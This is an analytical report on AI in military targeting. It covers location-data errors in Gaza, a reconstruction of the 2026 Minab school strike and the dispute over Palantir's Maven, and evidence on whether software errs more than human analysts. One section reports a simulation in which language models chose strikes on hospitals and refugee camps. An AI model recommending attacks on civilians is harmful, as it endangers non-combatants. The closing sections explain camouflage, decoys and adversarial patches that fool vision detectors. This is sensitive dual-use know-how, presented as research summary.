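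The other way is to obtain the phone's own satellite-positioning data. This is usually accurate to a few metres in the open but less accurate indoors, and it does not reliably show which floor of a block of flats the phone is on. Human Rights Watch concludes that neither method alone is accurate enough for a precision attack. An alert that a man is "at home" can make the phone's position seem more accurate than it is, because the operator already has the exact address. If the phone is in the house next door, the bomb still goes to the address in the file.

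The target may also leave before the bomb falls. The officers told +972 Magazine that a long time could pass between the alert and the bombing, and one said he had often attacked a house when the target was not there. Another officer described a case in which the army understood that a man was at home between eight and ten in the evening, and the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. By then the man had moved his own family to another house, but two other families with children were still in the building.

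Even a small chance of leaving adds up over several hours. If a man has a 5 per cent chance of going out in any hour, the chance that he is still there after six hours is 0.95 to the power of six, or about 74 per cent. The system may have been right when it issued the alert. An operator can remove most of this error by checking again just before the strike, but the officers said this happened only some of the time. They also said that, for junior militants, the army stopped assessing afterwards whom it had hit. Without those assessments, it could not learn how often its locations were wrong.

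The army also used phone data to help estimate how many civilians were nearby. Another Israeli tool divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone locations to estimate how much of each block's population had left after the October 2023 evacuation order. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut the electricity, so many people could not charge their phones. The tool could therefore count a family with dead phones as having left. In data that the army seems to have published online by accident, Human Rights Watch also found population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not establish exactly how the army used these figures, but an officer who relied on them could attack the correct building while wrongly believing it was nearly empty.

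### The morning at Minab

Strikes can hit the wrong building, even though buildings should be easier to target correctly than people, who can move or change SIM cards. In the deadliest reported strike of the war, an accurate missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike relied on a record that was many years out of date.

The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026), pieced together the morning of 28 February from satellite imagery, video and interviews. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. At about 9.40 school staff learnt that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools nationwide were closing. Ten minutes before he heard the explosions, one father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered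 a lift to two young relatives, who told him their own father was on his way.

The provincial governor said the strike on the school happened at around 10.45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was part of an attack on the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and satellite images taken afterwards show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

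### Why the death tolls differ

Published tolls range from about 156 to more than 180. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that there were at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and thought this was an undercount. State media reported around 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Early American reports often gave a toll of at least 175, which The New York Times (2026) attributed to Iranian officials.

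In April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists the dead as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same total from Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers.

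Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It put the death toll between 157 and 168. It included one victim, known only by profession, in just the upper figure because that person may already be on the list by name.

The totals differ for ordinary reasons. The explosions left many bodies in pieces, which made the dead hard to count. Some totals include the unborn child, and "children" is a wider category than "students". Iran had shut down the internet on the day of the strike, so Amnesty International (2026) could not speak directly to any witness or bereaved family. The Iranian government also made the number 168 into a symbol, though nobody in authority published the victims' names. Iran's negotiating team called itself "Minab 168", and its football team wore the figure on golden pins at the World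 Cup.

The figure of 168 also changed meaning as it spread. Some reports give it as the total, while others, citing state media, give it as the number of children and add 14 adults. IranWire examined another official inconsistency. The authorities kept calling the building a girls' school although boys were among the dead. In the prosecutor's count, 73 of the 120 students were boys. The Airwars minimum is the safest figure because each death it includes is matched to a name.

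### How a school stayed on a list of military sites

The school building had once belonged to the base. According to The New York Times, Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. Satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's account, in which the walls and entrances were complete by about 2017 and the football field appeared in images from 2018. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

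American databases continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, sent CENTCOM an entry for the building with a code that marked it as military, and CENTCOM officers turned the entry into coordinates. The New York Times reports that the agency had not made the Iranian navy a priority for years because it had concentrated on missiles, China and North Korea. Nobody had a strong reason to look at Minab again until the navy became a main target of the war.

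In 2019 one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool was not connected to the database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Officials later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

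The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old in which the school was not visible. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls had gone up and the football field had appeared in commercial images. If the officials' pictures were older than that, newer ones would have solved the problem. Otherwise, the pictures contained signs of a school that nobody recognised, and somebody would have needed to ask what the markings were.

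### The checks that did not catch it

CENTCOM was supposed to check what it received. Officers are expected to update old DIA entries with recent satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. However, formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is not publicly known whether CENTCOM asked for it.

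Senior commanders may also have had an explicit warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders knew that some of their information was old, even if they did not know that this building was a school.

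Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and that with Maven much of the work took minutes.

Two other protections had become weaker. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that these lists were well known to be out of date, and that cuts to the centre had stopped its work on updating them. CENTCOM's own civilian-harm team had gone from ten people to one, and according to Bloomberg's sources nobody on that team reviewed the site. A school that is on the target list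 and missing from the no-strike list has very little protection, because every routine search wrongly indicates that it is a valid target.

Many people reviewed the target. The New Indian Express, in its account of Bloomberg's findings, lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. The problem is that these checks were not independent. A lawyer asked whether the law permits an attack on a naval facility will normally say yes, but his approval adds no evidence that the target is a naval facility. An officer at a later stage may still treat that approval as a reason for confidence in the classification.

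A strike can also hit the wrong building without any modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that maintaining databases was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because his staff had too much else to do.

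### The dispute over Maven

In the first weeks after the strike, officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software caused the mistake, and that officials thought this unlikely. A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued in more detail that people were at fault in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

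According to Albergotti, the base was a deliberate target from a list that the United States had built up over decades, so no software was needed to find it. Reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something had looked odd, they would normally have had a computer-vision program compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anybody did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program could have searched the web or compared the pictures. The procedure was weak because the program looked for changes only after a person became suspicious, and people with only the old information had little reason to suspect anything.

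Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, gives software a larger role. More than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, the shortened schedule, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. According to Hindustan Times, some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They apparently thought the program was checking for these problems, so they had less reason to check themselves.

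Palantir replied that other people were responsible for the data in the system and for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It added that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. The first statement is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because users can rely on a program for a job its maker never promised it would do. People familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg much the same thing. Nobody outside the government and the company can test the second statement without the records of what Maven displayed.

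Despite their differing headlines, both accounts trace the mistake to an outdated record that people had failed to correct, and neither claims that a program chose the school by itself. They differ on whether Maven's presence made people less likely to find the mistake. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know than Albergotti's, because the inquiry had by then interviewed the people involved. But Bloomberg's sources were still anonymous, and some may have preferred to blame a contractor's product rather than their commanders.

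CNN's report complicates the explanation, because if the platform was already warning users that the intelligence was old, CENTCOM did not need Maven to discover it. The alerts and Maven may have been separate systems used by different people. So many entries may also have carried alerts that the alerts no longer helped users choose which entries to check. In that case, a question about the playground would have been much more useful than a warning about the file's date.

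Whether Maven proposed the school as a target is still unknown. The reports that it generated hundreds of targets for the first day do not name the school, and Maven could have processed a target that came from an old list. Its speed mattered in either case. Maven did not update old photographs, and it left staff less time to notice them than they had when they worked through target lists by hand.

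After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, but gave no number. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder propose a simpler check, which would automatically compare each entry with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Either check could have raised a doubt about Minab, if the commanders had not bypassed it as they reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts.

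The inquiry's report might settle several of these points, but the Pentagon has not released it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April, and that CENTCOM then kept them for further examination. His sources also said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual full post-strike review of imagery and other intelligence. A US official told him that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. A UN-backed mission has reached its own conclusion on whether the strike was lawful.

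In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials said the work had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon's formal answer is that the investigation is ongoing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon said it had finished.

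## Do automated systems make more mistakes than the people they assist?

The public evidence does not settle this. People misidentify targets often, and in the few published tests software was worse than people at recognising objects. But those tests cover only one part of targeting, and armed forces rarely say which strikes used software.

### How people misidentify targets

Larry Lewis studied American military operations at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other government clients. In a paper on autonomous weapons (CNA 2018), he attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In an area where coalition troops came under attack every day, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. After a firefight, a sniper shot at a farmer in a ditch, believing he was a combatant. A helicopter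 crew who thought they were preventing an ambush attacked a convoy of women and children. Soldiers also misidentify each other, and friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

Lewis's "about half" is a share of the harm, so it shows that misidentification is a major cause of civilian deaths, but not how often a soldier or analyst gets an identification wrong. Suppose that troops misidentified civilians in 50 engagements. They were wrong in 0.5 per cent of engagements if they opened fire 10,000 times, but in 10 per cent if they opened fire 500 times.

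The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is the best-known recent case. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members. US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

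One of the main findings of the Air Force inspector general's investigation was confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes (Mahshie, 2021, *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*). Once the analysts suspected Ahmadi, his ordinary stops and errands looked like preparations for a bombing. The inspector general also found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*).

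### What software could add

Software can check every entry on a list against new images and public records without getting tired or bored. An analyst who has watched drone video for ten hours will miss things. A routine web search might have found the school at Minab.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, argue that the debate has mostly focused on stopping AI from being indiscriminate and has neglected how AI could protect civilians. CNA looks for the specific ways in which harm happens, then asks which of them software could prevent. *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that CNA's researchers analysed more than 2,000 incidents and found 12 pathways to harm, at least one of which was present in every case. Lewis's earlier paper suggests using machine learning to work out what normal civilian activity looks like in an area, estimate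 harm to bystanders, and predict damage to services such as water and power.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to check a set of data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. It also quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, as saying that planners in the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria told him a target could take more than 45 days to approve. If software does the same checks in an hour, commanders can approve targets faster without checking less. However, the tool can only find a school that appears in one of the data sources its users choose.

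It is unclear whether software would have prevented the Kabul strike. A vision model might have detected a child near the car, but it could not have determined what was in the containers. A program that searched employment records might have identified Ahmadi as an aid worker, if anybody had known his name.

People can also improve without much new technology. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its procedures, and planners began to establish what normal civilian life looked like before an operation. Lewis found that these changes reduced civilian casualties, apparently without making the missions less effective. CNA (2024) lists four general failures behind civilian harm: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and a failure to consider ways of reducing harm. Better software would help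 with the second and perhaps the third, but it would do little about the fourth, as when a commander never asks whether there is a safer way to attack. A fair test should therefore compare software with people who follow good procedures, because a comparison with a careless process would favor almost any software.

### How accurate object recognition is

The most quoted test results for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, they show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The developers have since had two years to improve the models, so these figures are weak evidence about how Maven performed in Iran.

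Earlier versions of Project Maven's models were worse. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent.

The Air Force had a similar problem with an experimental targeting program in 2021. It was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. An operator who trusted that rating would have accepted about three wrong answers for every right one. Such overconfidence is more dangerous than low accuracy alone, because operators can't use the program's confidence rating to decide when to check its results.

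These failures all happen because a model learns from examples, and its accuracy on similar images is a poor guide to how it will do with snow, smoke, a new camera angle or camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives against targets in the open. Iran's fixed military sites may fit that description.

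But Matviyuk was describing missed targets, and missing a tank does not kill a civilian. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between missing a target and wrongly marking a civilian vehicle as one. Suppose one program finds 60 of 100 tanks and wrongly marks two civilian lorries, while another finds 84 and wrongly marks 30. The second finds more tanks but puts 15 times as many civilian vehicles on the list. The published Maven figures do not separate missed targets from false positives, so they cannot show which program, or which analyst, is more dangerous to civilians.

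They also compare software alone with people alone. In practice the two work together, and the pair may do better than either alone if the analyst catches the software's mistakes, or worse if he trusts it too much.

### More targets, more mistakes

A system can be more accurate than the people it replaces and still hit more of the wrong targets, because it produces so many more. With invented error rates:

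| Process | Targets | Share wrong | Wrong targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Fast and more accurate | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Fast, with no more mistakes in total | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The faster process makes fewer mistakes per target but six times as many in total. If the number of targets rises tenfold, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the total the same. Crootof (2026) makes this argument about scale in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* and adds that the technology can make people overconfident in bad results. Even Albergotti, who blames people for the Minab strike, warns that automation could make deadly errors on a large scale.

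The answer to this argument is that the slow process might eventually have reached 1,000 targets too, and would then have made 50 mistakes, 20 more than the faster one. So it matters a great deal whether speed brings forward attacks that would have happened anyway or leads to extra ones. When the targets are a fixed set of missile sites, much of the effect may be that attacks happen sooner. But if an intelligence service can always find more members of an armed group to target, many of the strikes are probably extra.

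The extra targets are also likely to be wrong more often, because analysts usually start with the targets they have the best evidence for. The error rate among the last few hundred could be well above the 3 per cent in the table, as with Lavender when the army lowered its threshold.

### What happened in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, is the one attempt to look for the effect of AI in records of real strikes. It compares alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. The table gives the figures as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

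| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is uncertain because 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes. Even if the risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap of this size in roughly one comparison out of four.

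The bigger difficulty is that American policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. A retired American general told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets had changed dramatically. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

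The dates make it even harder to separate the causes. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be more informative, because the looser rules applied throughout both. Even then, the contractors and the new approval procedure could explain a difference, and nine months might contain too few strikes to show one.

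Nobody outside the government knows which strikes Maven contributed to. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors played a part and that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, gives the order of events correctly, but readers may easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a reasonable reply to people who say that AI has already made American strikes safer, but the figures do not show that it made them more dangerous.

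The counts are also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of all the group's Somalia records, estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while those forces had confirmed five deaths. The estimate includes incidents that at least two credible sources reported. It is probably closer to the truth than the official figure, but local reporting may have improved or worsened between the two periods.

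### Language models in a simulated war

Language models may make a different sort of mistake, because they can recommend what to attack as well as identify what is in a picture. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, each country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, including diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds of strike were against military targets, five against civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five against dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

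| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA and Gemini were the only two models whose average numbers of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, some of which could be lawful. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties expected from each type of civilian and dual-use strike, based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

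Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (six countries, each taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns). LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation were about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions, and Gemini's 0.90 were under 0.4 per cent. Even these rates are too high, because an adviser should never propose bombing a refugee camp.

The test measured the models' willingness to strike, not their accuracy in identifying targets. The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so a model that chose it had not misidentified anything. Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models, and he acknowledges that a menu in which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression. He used ordinary commercial models without military training, and did not test Claude, which commanders reportedly used with Maven in Iran. His results are a good reason to test a model before using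 it to plan attacks, but they do not show that officers with the same menu would have done better.

### What a fair comparison would need

Lewis proposed in 2018 that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. He had already made a similar comparison for drones. Common Dreams (2013) reports that he used military data from Afghanistan, from mid-2010 to mid-2011, and found drone strikes about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. President Obama had recently said that conventional airpower was less precise than drones. Lewis's study shows that armed forces can have the total numbers of engagements, which outsiders lack and which are needed to calculate such rates. But drones and crewed aircraft may have had different missions, so the comparison could not show how much of the difference was due to the aircraft.

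A fair comparison would give analysts and software the same targets. A tester could take several thousand old nominations, including ones that commanders rejected, and give the same evidence and the same amount of time to analysts alone, to software alone and to analysts using the software. The rejected nominations matter because investigators mostly examine the sites of strikes, so a sample of past strikes would leave out the mistakes that reviewers caught.

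Testers also have to get the right answers from a source other than the files they are testing. For buildings, that could mean visits, local records or dated photographs. For people, as with the sample check of Lavender, there may be no independent source. The test would have to count missed targets and false positives separately, and report results for bad weather, crowded cities and unfamiliar terrain as well as the average.

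A test comparing the methods would also have to be large. A tester would need about 1,500 targets for each method to distinguish reliably between error rates of 5 and 3 per cent if each method assessed a different set. Fewer might be enough if all the methods assessed the same targets.

Such a test would still not measure the effect of volume. To measure that, armed forces would have to publish how many targets they nominated, approved and attacked in a given period, how many civilians they harmed, and which strikes used software. The Pentagon rarely discloses even which strikes used software, so Shabibi had to compare dates in Somalia instead of strikes with and without Maven.

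## Can an adversary make a targeting system miss a real target or strike a false one?

Yes, and the cheapest methods, camouflage and decoys, are older than computers. Camouflage makes a system miss a real target, and a decoy makes it mark a false one. Neither requires knowledge of the software, because both change what the sensor records. Since about 2013, researchers have also studied how to use knowledge of a particular model to design patterns that cause it to make errors. These patterns work well on digital images, but there is much less evidence that they work on real vehicles filmed from the air.

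### Mixing up SIM cards

When a strike relies on a selector such as a phone or SIM card, the target can avoid it by giving the phone or card to somebody else. In February 2014 The Intercept quoted a former American drone operator on how Taliban leaders did this. According to the passage in Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data*, at meetings they put all their SIM cards in a bag, mixed them up and each left with a different one. Some leaders also handed out cards at random within their units. The American system linked some targets to as many as 16 SIM cards each.

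Mixing SIM cards at a meeting protects a leader by moving the danger to whoever now has his card. If ten men mix their cards at random, an analyst who keeps following the leader's card after the meeting has a 90 per cent chance of following somebody else. If everyone at the meeting is a commander, that person may also be on the target list. If the cards went to ordinary units, he is more likely to be a fighter whom nobody has designated.

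Civilians could also end up with the SIM cards without anyone intending to deceive. According to the longer extract in Seenthis' *The NSA’s Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program*, targets who did not know about the tracking lent their phones to friends, spouses and children. A strike could then kill the wrong person even if the NSA had identified the right SIM card. All this comes from one former operator, but it fits what happened in Takhar.

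### Striped trucks and mannequins

The best-documented recent attempts to deceive software come from the war in Ukraine. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American-made drone that costs about $6,000, against Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone completes the attack. By early June, Russian forces had painted zebra stripes on some trucks.

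Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, said in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model learned from. He thought it might be more effective than many people realise, but only briefly, because the developers could retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the paint, and a truck with black and white swirls had already appeared. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, said that Ukraine was also continuously adapting, but he gave no details.

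Retraining could also endanger civilians, who use the same roads. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, said that a model trained on military buses should not extend the category to school buses. A developer who teaches a model that army trucks can be any colour removes one of the features that distinguish them from civilian lorries.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a road carries 50 army trucks and 950 civilian lorries, and that a detector marks 40 of the trucks and 10 of the lorries, so its precision is 80 per cent. After the Russians repaint their trucks, the detector finds only 15 of them. The operators lower the threshold until it finds 40 again, but it now also marks 60 lorries, so its precision falls to 40 per cent. The camouflage has then moved some of the danger from soldiers to lorry drivers.

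Later in 2026, Russian troops reportedly set up false firing positions beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with mock machine guns and uniformed mannequins in pickup trucks. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says the decoys are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, but there is no reliable data on whether they work. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* says part of the evidence is a 12-second video on a Ukrainian Telegram channel.

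Ukraine uses decoys on a larger scale. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars to the armed forces. Ukraine's air force commander later said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy aircraft, according to Berliner Zeitung. He had an interest in saying so. Also, a person choosing targets from drone video could have made the same mistake as a program.

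A decoy can also be a signal. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a night in January 2025 when its author was at a command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and did not know who held a certain trench. He pretended to be in it and radioed for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check. The call deceived people, and the author, who now runs a company that develops decoys, proposes that decoys could also deceive automated classifiers but says he has not observed this.

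The evidence from Iran is weaker. In March 2026, Soha's *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?*, a Vietnamese article relaying the Turkish agency Ilkha, reported that Iranian units had painted life-size aircraft and helicopters on the ground. Patricia Marins, an independent analyst, suggested that a Mi-17 helicopter in an Israeli strike video was one of these paintings. Neither Israel nor the United States had confirmed hitting one.

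### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. A camera image is a long list of numbers, which give the brightness and colour of each pixel. Call that list x, the correct label y and the model f. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. Training a model means adjusting it to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

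maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the largest change allowed. The formula describes a search for the change that makes the model most wrong, among all changes too small for a person to notice.

A very small change to an image can be enough to change a model's answer because an image has so many pixels. A simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and answer "truck" if the total is above zero. Suppose a picture scores 0.6, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers it by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.4, and the model no longer answers "truck". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01.

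### From pixels to printed patterns

To use the formula directly, an attacker would need to alter the image after the camera has taken it, but an army that wants to hide a truck can usually alter only the truck. Researchers therefore design adversarial patches, printed patterns that may be very conspicuous but cover only a limited area.

A patch also has to work in images that its designer has never seen. The usual method is to choose the pattern P that gives the lowest average score over many images x and viewing conditions θ, such as height, angle and light:

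minimise E[S(x, θ, P)] over P

S is the detector's confidence that the vehicle is there, and E is the average. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses a version of this formula with extra terms that favour colours a printer can reproduce.

A pattern is much less effective when it has to work across different vehicles and heights. In one of their simulations, Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 overhead images of vehicles, and the attack succeeded in all 24. A single printable pattern for every vehicle and height succeeded in only ten.

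Distance weakens a patch because the camera blurs its details together. If each pixel represents 5.6 centimetres of ground, a pattern two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, and most of the fine detail that misled the model is lost. In simulated tests against one model, the success rate from nearly overhead was 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The rate also depended on the viewing angle. Averaged over all heights, it was 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees.

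The attacker may also not know which model the enemy uses. Shrestha and colleagues designed their pattern against two models and also tried it on others. Against models that label an image pixel by pixel, its success rate ranged from about 2 to 78 per cent. *ColorFD* (2026) proposes a way to design patches without access to the model's internals, but notes that researchers still test physical attacks mostly on digital images.

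Bad weather weakens both adversarial patches and the detectors they are meant to fool. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added artificial rain, fog, snow and changes of light to their test images. A roof patch cut the detector's confidence by 73 per cent without these effects and by 64 per cent with them. But even with no patch, the effects lowered the detector's average precision, which falls when it misses objects or marks false ones, from 56 to 34 per cent.

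### What happened when researchers printed them

Three teams have tested printed patches against detectors for overhead images, with very different results. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) published their tests in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), mostly from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published theirs in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The third team was Shrestha and colleagues.

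| | Digital or simulated test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Detector's confidence fell by 71–88% (random patterns: 22–51%) | Three cars filmed from 40–60 metres: confidence fell by 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Best case: average precision fell from 0.45 to 0.00 | One Jeep in 22 drone videos: no effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Success on detectors at most 2.6 percentage points above a plain decal | Two toy vehicles: no success in 21 pairs of photographs |

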